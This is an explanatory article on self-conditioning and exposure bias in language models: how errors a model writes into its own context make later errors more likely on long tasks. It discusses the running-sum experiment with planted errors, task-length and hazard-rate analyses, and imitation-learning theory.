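# How language models' earlier mistakes make later mistakes more likely in long tasks

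## How a model's own output becomes its input

Self-conditioning is the tendency of language models to make more mistakes in long tasks once their input contains their own earlier mistakes. It matters most in tasks with many dependent steps, such as keeping a ledger or repairing a large program, where a model may produce hundreds of outputs and each becomes part of the input for the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) described the effect under this name in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, after finding that models' accuracy on a very simple task fell as the task went on, by more than the growing length of the text could explain.

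### The generation loop

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. If c is the prompt and x1, x2 and x3 are the first tokens of the reply, the probability of the reply is P(x1 | c) × P(x2 | c, x1) × P(x3 | c, x1, x2), and so on. From the second token of the reply onwards, each prediction depends on the model's own earlier output as well as the prompt. Ordinary generation never deletes a token, so a model that has written something false can only correct it in the text that follows.

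The same thing happens on a larger scale in a conversation. The context is all the text a model reads before producing its next output. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* explains that each response becomes part of the input for the next, along with everything that came before.

An agent is a model that acts through tools in a loop run by a program called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either writes a final message for the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the request and the result to the unchanged prompt, and sends the whole history back to the model. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the user sees an answer. The model's only information about the earlier part of the task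 is the text in that history and whatever it can look up again with its tools.

The full sequence of inputs, outputs and actions in one run of a task is a trajectory; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives "transcript" and "trace" as other words for it. A turn is one exchange within a trajectory, an input followed by the model's reply. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, however many tool calls that takes.)

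Models also differ in how much they write before they answer. Training, largely by reinforcement learning, leads a thinking model to write a long reasoning trace first. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, whereas ordinary training rewards it for matching an example text. A non-thinking model answers directly, or after some brief working if the prompt asks for it. Whether old reasoning traces stay in the context depends on the system. By default, Anthropic's software keeps them for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and removes them for earlier ones, so two models with the same visible conversation may have different text in their contexts.

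### An error enters the record

Suppose a model receives a list that assigns a number to each of several words. It then gets one word per turn, and must answer each time with the total so far. An invented run might go like this:

| Turn | Word and value | Model's answer | True total | Update from the model's previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp, +12 | 12 | 12 | correct |
| 2 | river, −7 | 5 | 5 | correct |
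| 3 | stone, +30 | 45 | 35 | wrong |
| 4 | cloud, +4 | 49 | 39 | correct |
| 5 | bread, −15 | 34 | 24 | correct |
| 6 | chair, +8 | 41 | 32 | wrong |

At turn 3, the model adds 30 to 5 and answers 45. The software appends 45 to the context just as it would have appended the correct answer, 35, with nothing to mark it as wrong. At turns 4 and 5, the model adds correctly but gets the wrong totals because it starts from 45. At turn 6, it makes a new mistake when adding 8 to 34, which should give 42.

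A scorer who compared each answer with the true total would count four errors here, although the model made only two. The difference can be much larger. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, process a long series of records and number each of its answers. Partway through, Serval changed the number on one of the model's own lines to be ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued counting from the false number, and its count was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. Every checked line was therefore wrong, even though the model had correctly added one each time.

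Sinha and colleagues therefore use two separate measures. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the update at a given turn is correct, given the model's own previous state. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to that point. The run in the table counts as correct at turns 1, 2, 4 and 5 for turn accuracy, but as a failure from turn 3 onwards for task accuracy. One run is not enough to tell whether the mistake at turn 3 contributed to the one at turn 6, since the model might have made the later mistake anyway.

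### The constant-error baseline

The simplest account of failure on long tasks gives earlier mistakes no influence at all. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the same at every step, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to one half. To find it, set p^t = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

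t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 the horizon is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. For p = 0.999 it is −0.6931 / −0.0010005, or 693 steps. Raising step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times as long. For values of p close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress that looks slow on short tests can mean fast growth in the length of task a model can finish.

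Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to data from METR, an organisation that measures which tasks agents can complete and how long those tasks take people. Ord measured task length in human working time and assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model is also memoryless, which means that an agent that has completed fifty minutes of work without failing is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started.

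Sinha and colleagues state that the formula depends on two assumptions: step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and the model does not correct itself, so any single error fails the task.

The chance that an output is wholly correct can be estimated by multiplying the chances that each token is correct. The best-known use of this formula is by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that models which write token by token are bound to fail at long outputs. With a 1% chance of error per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be wholly correct only about 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models routinely correct themselves mid-answer and that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens. The second point weakens LeCun's argument only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, because spreading the same errors unevenly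 barely changes the chance of a wholly correct answer. Self-correction is generally the more serious objection, but it has little force when a model keeps a running total, because every later sum builds on the wrong one. In their test of running totals, Sinha and colleagues drew the numbers from the whole range between −99 and 99, partly so that a second error would seldom cancel the first by accident.

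### Compounding errors and a rising error rate

Under the formula p^t, the hundredth step is as likely to be right as the first, and only the chance of having got every step right so far shrinks. People often describe this as errors "compounding", which can be mistaken for a rising error rate, where the hundredth step itself goes wrong more often than the first.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for a rise of this kind. If q is the chance of an error at a step when no earlier step contains an error, and each earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the chance of an error at every later step, then the chance of an error at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). The paper offers this as an intuition and does not estimate c from data. With the illustrative values q = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the error rate is 1% at the first step, 2.6% at the fiftieth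 and 7.1% at the hundredth. A run of 100 steps then contains about three errors on average, compared with one at a constant error rate of 1%.

Yet the chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is 37% in both cases. A run with no errors so far has none in its context, so its risk of error at the next step is still q. Self-conditioning affects only the steps after the first mistake, so it changes turn accuracy but not task accuracy, which is measured only up to the first error.

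Another reason success rates on whole tasks are a poor guide is that, as Serval points out, they decline with task length whether the error rate is constant or rising. Researchers have tried to infer the error rate from such curves, with conflicting results. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found failure rates that fall as a task proceeds. That would be hard to reconcile with self-conditioning. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this type cannot establish such a fall, because each length is measured on different tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work on half of all tasks, and never fails on the other half, its success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour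 tasks and about 56% on three-hour tasks. Each extra hour appears to reduce the success rate by a smaller proportion, from 25% to 17% to 10%, though the failure rate is constant within every task.

Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same task, which carry more information, and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of METR's two data releases, the comparison suggested a rising rate. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in the newer release it changes with how METR obtained the human working times. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models over 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones, faster than the constant-error formula predicts for most of the models, and the paper attributes this to errors that cause further errors. But success then levelled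 off, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, and here too longer tasks may be harder in other ways.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that the constant-error formula best fit whole-task success in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, so a good fit to whole-task success is weak evidence that the error rate per step is constant. One early mistake carried forward, as in Serval's counter, can also cause such a drop unless the scorer judges each step from the model's own previous state.

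### Two explanations for falling turn accuracy

Turn accuracy meets that condition. Sinha and colleagues measured it for seven models from two open families, on a running-total task like the invented one, and found that it fell as the turns went on, although most of the models were almost perfect at the first step. Inherited errors cannot explain the decline, because each turn is scored from whatever the model last answered. Harder turns cannot explain it either, because every turn requires the same two operations, one lookup and one addition. A constant error rate would have kept turn accuracy at p, so the assumption of a constant rate is false for these models on this task.

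Two things do change as the turns go by. The context gets longer, and it comes to contain more mistakes.

Long-context degradation is the loss of accuracy that comes from the length of the input, whatever the text contains. Good independent evidence supports it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that, across five models and four tasks, performance could fall as the input grew longer, even when the models retrieved all the relevant information and the input held no distractions. Anthropic warns developers of the same decline, which it calls "context rot". If length were the whole explanation, a hundred correct answers in the context would do as much harm as a hundred answers that included twenty mistakes.

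Self-conditioning is the explanation that mistakes in a model's earlier output lead it to make more. Much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a wrong sum is a more likely continuation when the text already contains wrong sums. The idea is related to exposure bias, an older concern about models that learn from correct text and then have to continue their own.

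In an ordinary run, length and mistakes increase together, so watching more runs will not separate their effects. An experimenter can separate them by editing the history. At turn 100, the experimenter replaces every wrong answer with the right one, keeps the number of turns and the format the same, and asks for the next answer. Sinha and colleagues call the corrected history "healed." If length is the only cause of the decline in accuracy, healing should make no difference. If self-conditioning is the only cause, accuracy should return to its level at turn 1. If both contribute, accuracy will recover partway, and the size of the recovery measures how much of the loss came from the model's own errors. For example, if a model scored 98% at turn 1, 80% at turn 100, and 92% at turn 100 with a healed history, length would account for 6 points of the loss and the model's own errors for the other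 12.

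## The running-sum experiment: planting errors in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues released their paper in September 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They wanted to test execution separately from planning and knowledge, because when an agent fails at a long task, it is often unclear whether it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or made a mistake on a step it knew how to do. In their example, an agent choosing a flight has to look up each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews and combine them with what it has found so far. The experiment reduces this kind of work to looking up a number and adding it to a total.

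### The task

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99 as its value. The total starts at 0. At each turn the model receives one word and must reply with the new total. If S(t) is the total after turn t, and v(t) is the value of the word given at that turn, then

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)

The model gets its plan for the turn from the word and all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary, so the experiment tests only execution. Every run uses the same 100 words, but each run gives them new values and draws them in a new random order, with repeats. All models get the same runs.

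Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The researchers ran each model 100 times. They prompted the models to write only the total, between two answer tags, so the models could not write out intermediate steps.

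Turn accuracy does not count an inherited wrong total as a new error, so it penalizes a model that corrects an earlier mistake. Suppose the true total is 120, the model has written 130, and the next word is worth −30. Turn accuracy counts 100 as correct and the true total, 90, as wrong. This hardly matters for models that answer directly, since to correct the total they would have to add up the whole list again in one step. When Sinha and colleagues gave such models two words in a single turn, even Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B could not reliably give the sum.

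### Results from unedited runs

At the first turn, every model except the two smallest was almost perfect. Task accuracy then fell quickly. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer in both families. *Bluesky Thread* (2025), which describes the paper's chart in words, puts the 50% horizon of the largest models at roughly 12 turns for Qwen3 and 9 for Gemma3.

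These horizons are surprisingly short. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have a horizon of 69 turns. A model that fails in half its runs within 15 turns makes mistakes at an average rate of about 4.5% per turn. Self-conditioning cannot explain the short horizons, because a run has no mistakes in its context until after it first fails.

One likely reason is that the first turn is easier than the rest. The total starts at zero, so the model can copy the first answer from the dictionary and doesn't have to add until turn 2. The sums also get bigger, and after 100 random values in this range the total is typically several hundred above or below zero, so later turns involve three-digit numbers. The turns aren't equally hard even though they all call for the same operations, so near-perfect accuracy at turn 1 is a poor guide to accuracy at turn 2 or turn 100.

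The larger models' longer horizons therefore show only that they make their first mistake later, not how they behave after it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may contain several circuits doing the same job, so that their errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model, but this helped much less than using a larger model.

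Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, while the context grew longer, the totals larger and the mistakes in view more numerous.

### Replacing the earlier answers

Since a model treats whatever answers stand in its context as its own, Sinha and colleagues could write histories with as many mistakes as they wanted:

1. Take the words and values for a run up to turn 100.
2. Choose an induced error rate, which is the share of earlier answers that will be wrong. At 0 the history is fully healed, and at 1 every earlier answer is wrong.
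3. Fill in the model's earlier answers at that rate, in the same format as real ones.
4. Give the model the word for turn 100 and let it answer.
5. Score that answer from the planted total that stands just before it in the history.
6. Repeat over many runs, then do the same at other induced error rates.

With a healed history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. Sinha and colleagues attribute this gap to long-context degradation. Some of it may come from the larger sums, since healing the history doesn't make the numbers smaller.

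Accuracy at turn 100 fell consistently as the induced error rate rose. The number of turns, the format and the words were the same in every condition, so this is strong evidence that the mistakes themselves reduce later accuracy. Unedited runs would have given weaker evidence, because a run with many early mistakes may have contained harder sums, which would also cause more mistakes later.

The clearest results come from three much larger models: DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, with about a trillion, and Qwen3-235B. None of them reasoned before answering. With a healed history all three were nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the context cost them very little. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, and in their case almost all of the loss came from the errors. (In the same test, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no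 such loss.)

### Whether larger models are more affected

Sinha and colleagues write in the abstract that self-conditioning does not shrink when the model is simply made larger. In the caption of the chart with the planted-error results, they make the stronger claim that larger size increases self-conditioning. The results support the first claim much better than the second.

The curves show accuracy falling with the induced error rate in models of all sizes, including the three largest. That is enough to show that size alone has not removed the effect. Whether the effect grows with size depends on how one measures it. Take two invented models:

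| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a healed history | 60% | 98% |
| Accuracy with half the earlier answers wrong | 40% | 70% |
| Loss in percentage points | 20 | 28 |
| Share of the original accuracy lost | 33% | 29% |
| Error rate multiplied by | 1.5 | 15 |

The large model loses somewhat more accuracy in points but a slightly smaller share of its accuracy. Measured by the ratio of error rates, it is ten times as affected. Part of the reason is that a model with high accuracy has more accuracy to lose. In this example, the large model is the better one to use in either condition.

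The number of runs also limits the comparison. With 100 runs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues could do only 20 to 50 runs for the largest models, which raises the standard error to between 7 and 11 points. A large, consistent fall in accuracy will still be visible despite that much noise, but a modest difference in how far two models' accuracy falls may not be.

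Other studies do not agree on the direction. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied errors that models made on their own in long factual answers. Chakrabarti split the answers into separate claims, checked them, and measured how often one unsupported claim followed another. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. After an unsupported claim, the chance was 1.08 times as high in the smallest model (about 80%) and 1.71 times as high in the largest (about 50%). So one unsupported claim went with an extra 6 percentage points of risk in the smallest model and 21 in the largest, although the largest was still more reliable in both situations.

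This is better evidence than the chart caption that the effect grows with size, because the growth appears in both the difference and the ratio. The smallest model's 74% could not have risen by a factor of more than 1.35, but its ratio of 1.08 is well below that limit. However, models know some topics worse than others, so unsupported claims would cluster even if none of them caused the next. Although Chakrabarti reduced this problem by using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, a single answer can still move from a familiar part of a topic to an obscure one.

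*Contextual Drag* (2026) found the opposite pattern in reasoning problems. When a model's context contains a failed attempt at the problem it is solving, that attempt makes similar errors more likely in the new one. Performance dropped most in smaller open models and less in frontier models, the most capable ones available. But the frontier models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Together, these studies show no general rule that self-conditioning grows or shrinks as models get larger. In models that answer the running-sum task directly, greater size delays the first mistake and raises accuracy on a clean history, but the models remain vulnerable to mistakes already in the context.

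### Checks on the result

Sinha and colleagues looked for more ordinary possible reasons for the models' failures, including randomness in the choice of tokens, which a setting called temperature controls. The main runs used a temperature of 0.6 for Gemma3 and, following Qwen's documentation, 0.7 for Qwen3. The same trends appeared at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most probable token.

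They also counted answers in the wrong format, which made up around 10% of answers overall and more for Qwen3-8B. That model sometimes wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", inside the answer tags. This broke the prompt's instructions, so it counted as an error. They conclude that format is not the main cause of failure, which seems right for turn accuracy. Task accuracy is more sensitive to format because a single badly formatted answer ends a run. If 10% of answers failed this way at every turn, more than half of all runs would be over by turn 7. Format errors are less of a concern for the planted-error comparison, because every history in it uses the same correct format.

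Further tests separated the parts of the task. Models were almost perfect over long runs in a test that only required looking up a word's value, and in another that only required adding two random numbers. In a third test, the prefix sum, the model received each number directly, with no dictionary, and added it to its previous total. Accuracy was much better than on the full task but still declined slowly. Errors therefore build up when the model has to carry a total from turn to turn, and adding the lookup makes accuracy considerably worse.

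Carrying a value is not always hard, though. In Serval's 400-step ledger task, Qwen3-8B also had to number its answers, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval points out that adding one to the previous number is close to continuing a pattern. The running sum instead requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at each step.

In the same ledger, the model also had to recognise records it had already seen, and it got worse at this late in the run. Serval looked only at steps where the model had made no earlier mistake of any kind. The error rate still rose, from about 1 in 900 steps in the first half to 1 in 77 in the second, and a repeat on another machine gave similar figures. Late in the run, the model had many more records to remember, and some repeated records had first appeared hundreds of steps earlier. This is weak evidence, because there were only five late errors on each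 machine, but it shows why a rising error rate should not count as self-conditioning until someone has tested the effect of earlier errors separately.

### What a planted error leaves out

The running sum is much simpler than the work people give to agents. The model repeats one action a hundred times, so its context fills with nearly identical exchanges. This may make it unusually likely to continue a pattern, including a pattern of wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues leave the effect of more varied actions to future work. They also note that they tested particular trained models, and that training a model on the task might change the result. They looked for the same effect in records of failed agent runs, but deciding which steps in those tasks were mistakes is partly a matter of judgement.

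The task also has no environment, which *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises as a limit of the existing evidence on self-conditioning. In a running sum, the total exists only in the context, so correcting it there removes the error completely. But if an agent has deleted the wrong file, correcting its history doesn't restore the file.

The experiment also doesn't show that models are bound to fail at long chains of exact steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns any data into a short fingerprint, through a long sequence of tool calls in which each step needs the results of earlier ones. The paper presents its result as a reason to be less pessimistic than the formula p^t suggests. Its system stored intermediate results outside the model and ran the arithmetic several times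 to catch mistakes. A model that must answer immediately, using only its own last total, has neither of these safeguards.

Planted errors may not affect a model in the same way as its own. The model might never have made the planted ones, so it could ignore them more easily than natural mistakes, or be misled by them more. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gives some evidence against the first possibility, because it found that mistakes in the context could mislead models even when the models were unlikely to make those mistakes unprompted. This supports using planted errors to show that an effect exists, but it doesn't show that a model's own errors have an effect of the same size.

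Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in their timing. If a model's error rate rises during a run, its own mistakes will be concentrated towards the end, while errors planted at an even rate will be spread over the whole history. If mistakes closer to the next answer affect it more, an evenly planted history could understate the harm done by the same number of natural mistakes.

A false answer in the history does not always lead to new mistakes. When Serval made the model's count ten too high, the model continued from the false number but kept adding one correctly. That was a single error in a very easy task, whereas Sinha and colleagues could fill a history with errors in a harder one. A test closer to ordinary use would compare the model's next answers in real runs containing its own mistakes with its next answers in corrected copies of those runs.

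### A toy model of the feedback

Some simple algebra helps to show how mistakes that cause further mistakes can add up. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from the experiment. Suppose the chance of an error at the next turn is

e = e0 + k × f

where f is the share of the answers so far that are wrong, e0 is the error rate with a clean history, and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is 0.5, a history made up entirely of wrong answers adds 50 percentage points to the error rate.

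In a very long run, f settles at the level where new errors arrive at the same rate as the share that is already there. Setting e equal to f gives f = e0 + k × f. Moving the terms with f to one side gives f × (1 − k) = e0, so for k below 1

f = e0 / (1 − k)

With e0 = 0.02 and no feedback, 2% of answers are wrong. The share doubles to 4% with k = 0.5 and rises to 20% with k = 0.9, even though the model's error rate with a clean history is still 2%. The share rises faster and faster as k approaches 1, because the formula divides by a number that approaches zero. It reaches 100% at k = 0.98, and at that value or higher the model drifts towards getting every answer wrong.

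It takes a long time to get there, because after 99 answers one more mistake changes f by only about one percentage point. The last column below gives the average share of wrong answers after 100 turns for runs that start with no history.

| Feedback k | Share of errors in the long run | Average share after 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 8.2% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 9.2% |
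| 0.98 | 100% | 9.9% |

After 100 turns, a model whose error rate will eventually reach 20% looks much like one whose error rate will reach 100%. Planting errors avoids this problem by letting the experimenter set f, the share of wrong answers in the history, to any value without waiting for the model to reach it. In the toy model, the error rate at turn 100 would increase linearly with f, starting at e0 with slope k. If the error rate were 2% with a healed (error-free) history and 47% with half the answers wrong, k would be 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

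Under the formula, a larger model could also start out more accurate than a smaller one and end up no better. Suppose it makes half as many errors on a clean history (e0 = 0.01), but its past mistakes raise its error rate more (k = 0.95). It would go about twice as long before its first mistake, but would still end up with 20% of its answers wrong, the same as the smaller model with k = 0.9.

The toy model ignores the length of the context and gives a mistake from ninety turns ago the same weight as the last one. It also exaggerates the effect of early mistakes: if the first answer is wrong then f is 100%, and with k = 0.9 the chance of an error at turn 2 jumps to 92%. It does let correct answers dilute earlier mistakes, unlike a formula in which each mistake permanently raises the error rate by a fixed amount. Its least safe assumption is probably that the error rate rises in a straight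 line with f. If the first few mistakes raised the error rate a lot and later ones added little, a short run of chance mistakes could push a model from a low error rate to a high one.

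## Exposure bias: training on correct text, running on one's own

The concern that a model's own mistakes could lead it to make more is over a decade old. It comes from the standard way of training language models, in which the model never has to continue from its own output.

### Teacher forcing

In teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a training text from the true tokens before it, whatever it would have written itself. For a text x1, x2, x3 and so on, training adjusts the model to reduce the sum

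−ln P(x1) − ln P(x2 | x1) − ln P(x3 | x1, x2) − ...

Every x here comes from the training text. Suppose the text is "two plus two is four" and the model would have chosen "three" as the third word. Training makes "two" more likely in that position, and the model still predicts the fourth word from "two plus two". When the model is in use, nothing corrects the third word, so the model has to continue from "two plus three".

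Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on correct preceding text and running it on its own text, which may contain mistakes. A wrong token makes the context less like the training data, which may make another wrong token more likely.

Two groups proposed remedies in 2015. Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces the true previous token with one the model has chosen, and does so more often as training goes on. But the next target still comes from the original text, so in the example above, scheduled sampling could train the model to finish "two plus three is" with "four". Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues let the model write a whole output, scored it, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. As Sinha and colleagues point out, such training teaches a model to correct its earlier mistakes.

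### Why one error can cost many

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, had already worked out how bad the problem could get. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner only on states the expert visited. If the expert is a driver who always kept the car in the middle of the lane, the learner has no examples of how to steer back from the edge.

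Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the expert's states, averaged over those steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Until its first error, the learner has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states.
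2. The chance that it has made an error by any given step is at most the sum of the error chances so far, which is at most εT.
3. After an error, the learner may be in a state it has never seen. In the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at every later step.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT per step, and at most εT × T = εT² over the whole task.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 errors, which means every step could be wrong. Suppose a learner always errs at step 1 but would make no error in any of the expert's later states. Its average error rate on the expert's states is 1%, but if it never recovers from the first error, it gets all 100 steps wrong.

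More ordinary learners make fewer mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. The formula describes a chain of yes-or-no answers in which each new error flips all later answers until another error flips them back. The table compares several assumptions, all with a 1% error rate in the states the expert visits.

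| What happens after an error | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing: later steps are unaffected | 1 |
| Later answers are flipped until the next new error | 28.7 |
| Every later step is wrong | 37.2 |
| Worst case, εT² | 100 |

So εT² is an upper bound, and the error rate alone doesn't predict where between 1 and 100 a real learner will fall. The growth also can't stay quadratic for long, because a task of T steps can't contain more than T mistakes.

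Fast growth in the total number of mistakes is also weak evidence of self-conditioning. In Kääriäinen's example, all the extra mistakes are inherited from earlier ones, and turn accuracy would stay at 99% throughout.

### Training on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that gives the learner examples of the states it will meet when it runs on its own. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the task itself, and the expert labels every state the learner visits with the right action. The learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. In the sum above, the expert would label "two plus three is" with "five", a correction that scheduled sampling lacks.

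How much this helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert performs the whole task, then hands the steps over to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds at most u to the cost, and only if the learner errs, which happens with probability ε on average. After T handovers, the extra cost is therefore at most uTε.

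For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 if u = 1, and 5 if the expert needs the equivalent of five lost steps to recover. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as 100, which brings the bound back to 100. In the running-sum task, suppose the expert always adds the new number correctly to the last answer. Then u is 1 under turn accuracy, but as large as the number of turns left if answers are scored against the true total.

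The ε in this formula also differs because it is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, which may be harder than the expert's. DAgger can only bring this rate close to the lowest that the learner's design allows. A learner with a 1% error rate on clean demonstrations may have a higher rate after its own mistakes.

Recent papers apply this analysis to language models. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) extends it to dialogue models trained on fixed conversations. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) uses DAgger to train a search system in which a wrong passage, once retrieved, stays in the query for all later steps.

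### The dispute over language models

None of this shows that language models come close to the worst case. He, Zhang and colleagues suspected in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) that they did not, partly because models trained without teacher forcing had not written convincingly better text.

Tianxing He and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of text: real articles, its own output, real articles with the words shuffled, and words drawn at random. If errors accumulate, the model should do much better after real text than after its own. They saw no noticeable difference. The model even wrote fairly good sentences after shuffled words, an ability they called self-recovery.

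Automatic measures gave much the same result. Starting from real text improved quality by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters also put the difference in quality at around 1%, and the difference in how well the continuation fitted the preceding text at around 3%. Replacing 30% of the words with random ones did lower quality, by about 10%. But the damage from shuffled text faded as the model wrote more, whereas accumulating errors would have made it grow.

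Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They treated text generation as imitation learning, with contexts as states and tokens as actions, and showed that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning under this framing. In their experiment, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. The expert was a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. At each token, the researchers measured how far the model's probabilities were from the expert's.

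Total error grew faster than the length of the text. It exceeded what the model's error rate on real text would predict by 61% when the software always picked the most probable token, by 39% under ordinary random sampling, and by 25% with more randomness. All these figures come from the same network, so the way the software picks tokens accounts for a good part of the accumulation. When the software always picked the most probable token, GPT-2 tended to get stuck repeating itself, and one continuation repeated the same sentence about a blockade over and over.

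Arora and colleagues call the growth near-quadratic, which makes it sound closer to the worst case than it was. Over 500 tokens, the total error would be 500 times the average error per token if errors never compounded, and 250,000 times in the worst case. An excess of 61% comes to about 800 times that average. The upper limit doesn't strictly apply to their measure, because it assumes an error of at most 1 per step and theirs has no maximum. The expert may also be a poor judge of text that looks nothing like Wikipedia, since it is a small model trained on Wikipedia.

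The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues looked mainly at short passages and judged the quality of the next 20 words, while Arora and colleagues added up small differences in probability over hundreds of tokens. A model can drift steadily away from what an expert would write and still produce readable sentences. Errors also matter less in open-ended writing, because a new sentence need not depend on a garbled one before it. In a running sum, every answer depends on the one before, so self-recovery in Wikipedia prose is weak evidence about long chains of exact steps.

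### Newer theory and measurements

He and colleagues also raised a theoretical objection. Teacher forcing reduces a sum that equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so reducing it on average brings the distribution of texts the model would write by itself closer to the distribution of real texts. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the two distributions would match, and a model sampling from its own probabilities would meet the same kinds of context as in training.

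Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe when this works. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, the guaranteed quality of the output improves with more data and doesn't depend on length. If no setting does, next-token training can amplify the error by a factor proportional to length. For example, if the best setting is 0.0001 from the true distribution, on a scale where a distance near 1 is a serious failure, training can produce a model about 0.1 away for texts of 1,000 tokens.

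They also proved that no training objective that sums a loss over tokens can avoid this in the worst case, including the objectives used in DAgger-style methods. A better method exists in principle but would take an impractical amount of computation. No model of limited size can represent all human text exactly, so real models fall into the unfavourable case. Still, this worst-case result only allows errors to grow with length and doesn't show that they do in any particular model. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) likewise proves an upper bound on exposure bias, for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

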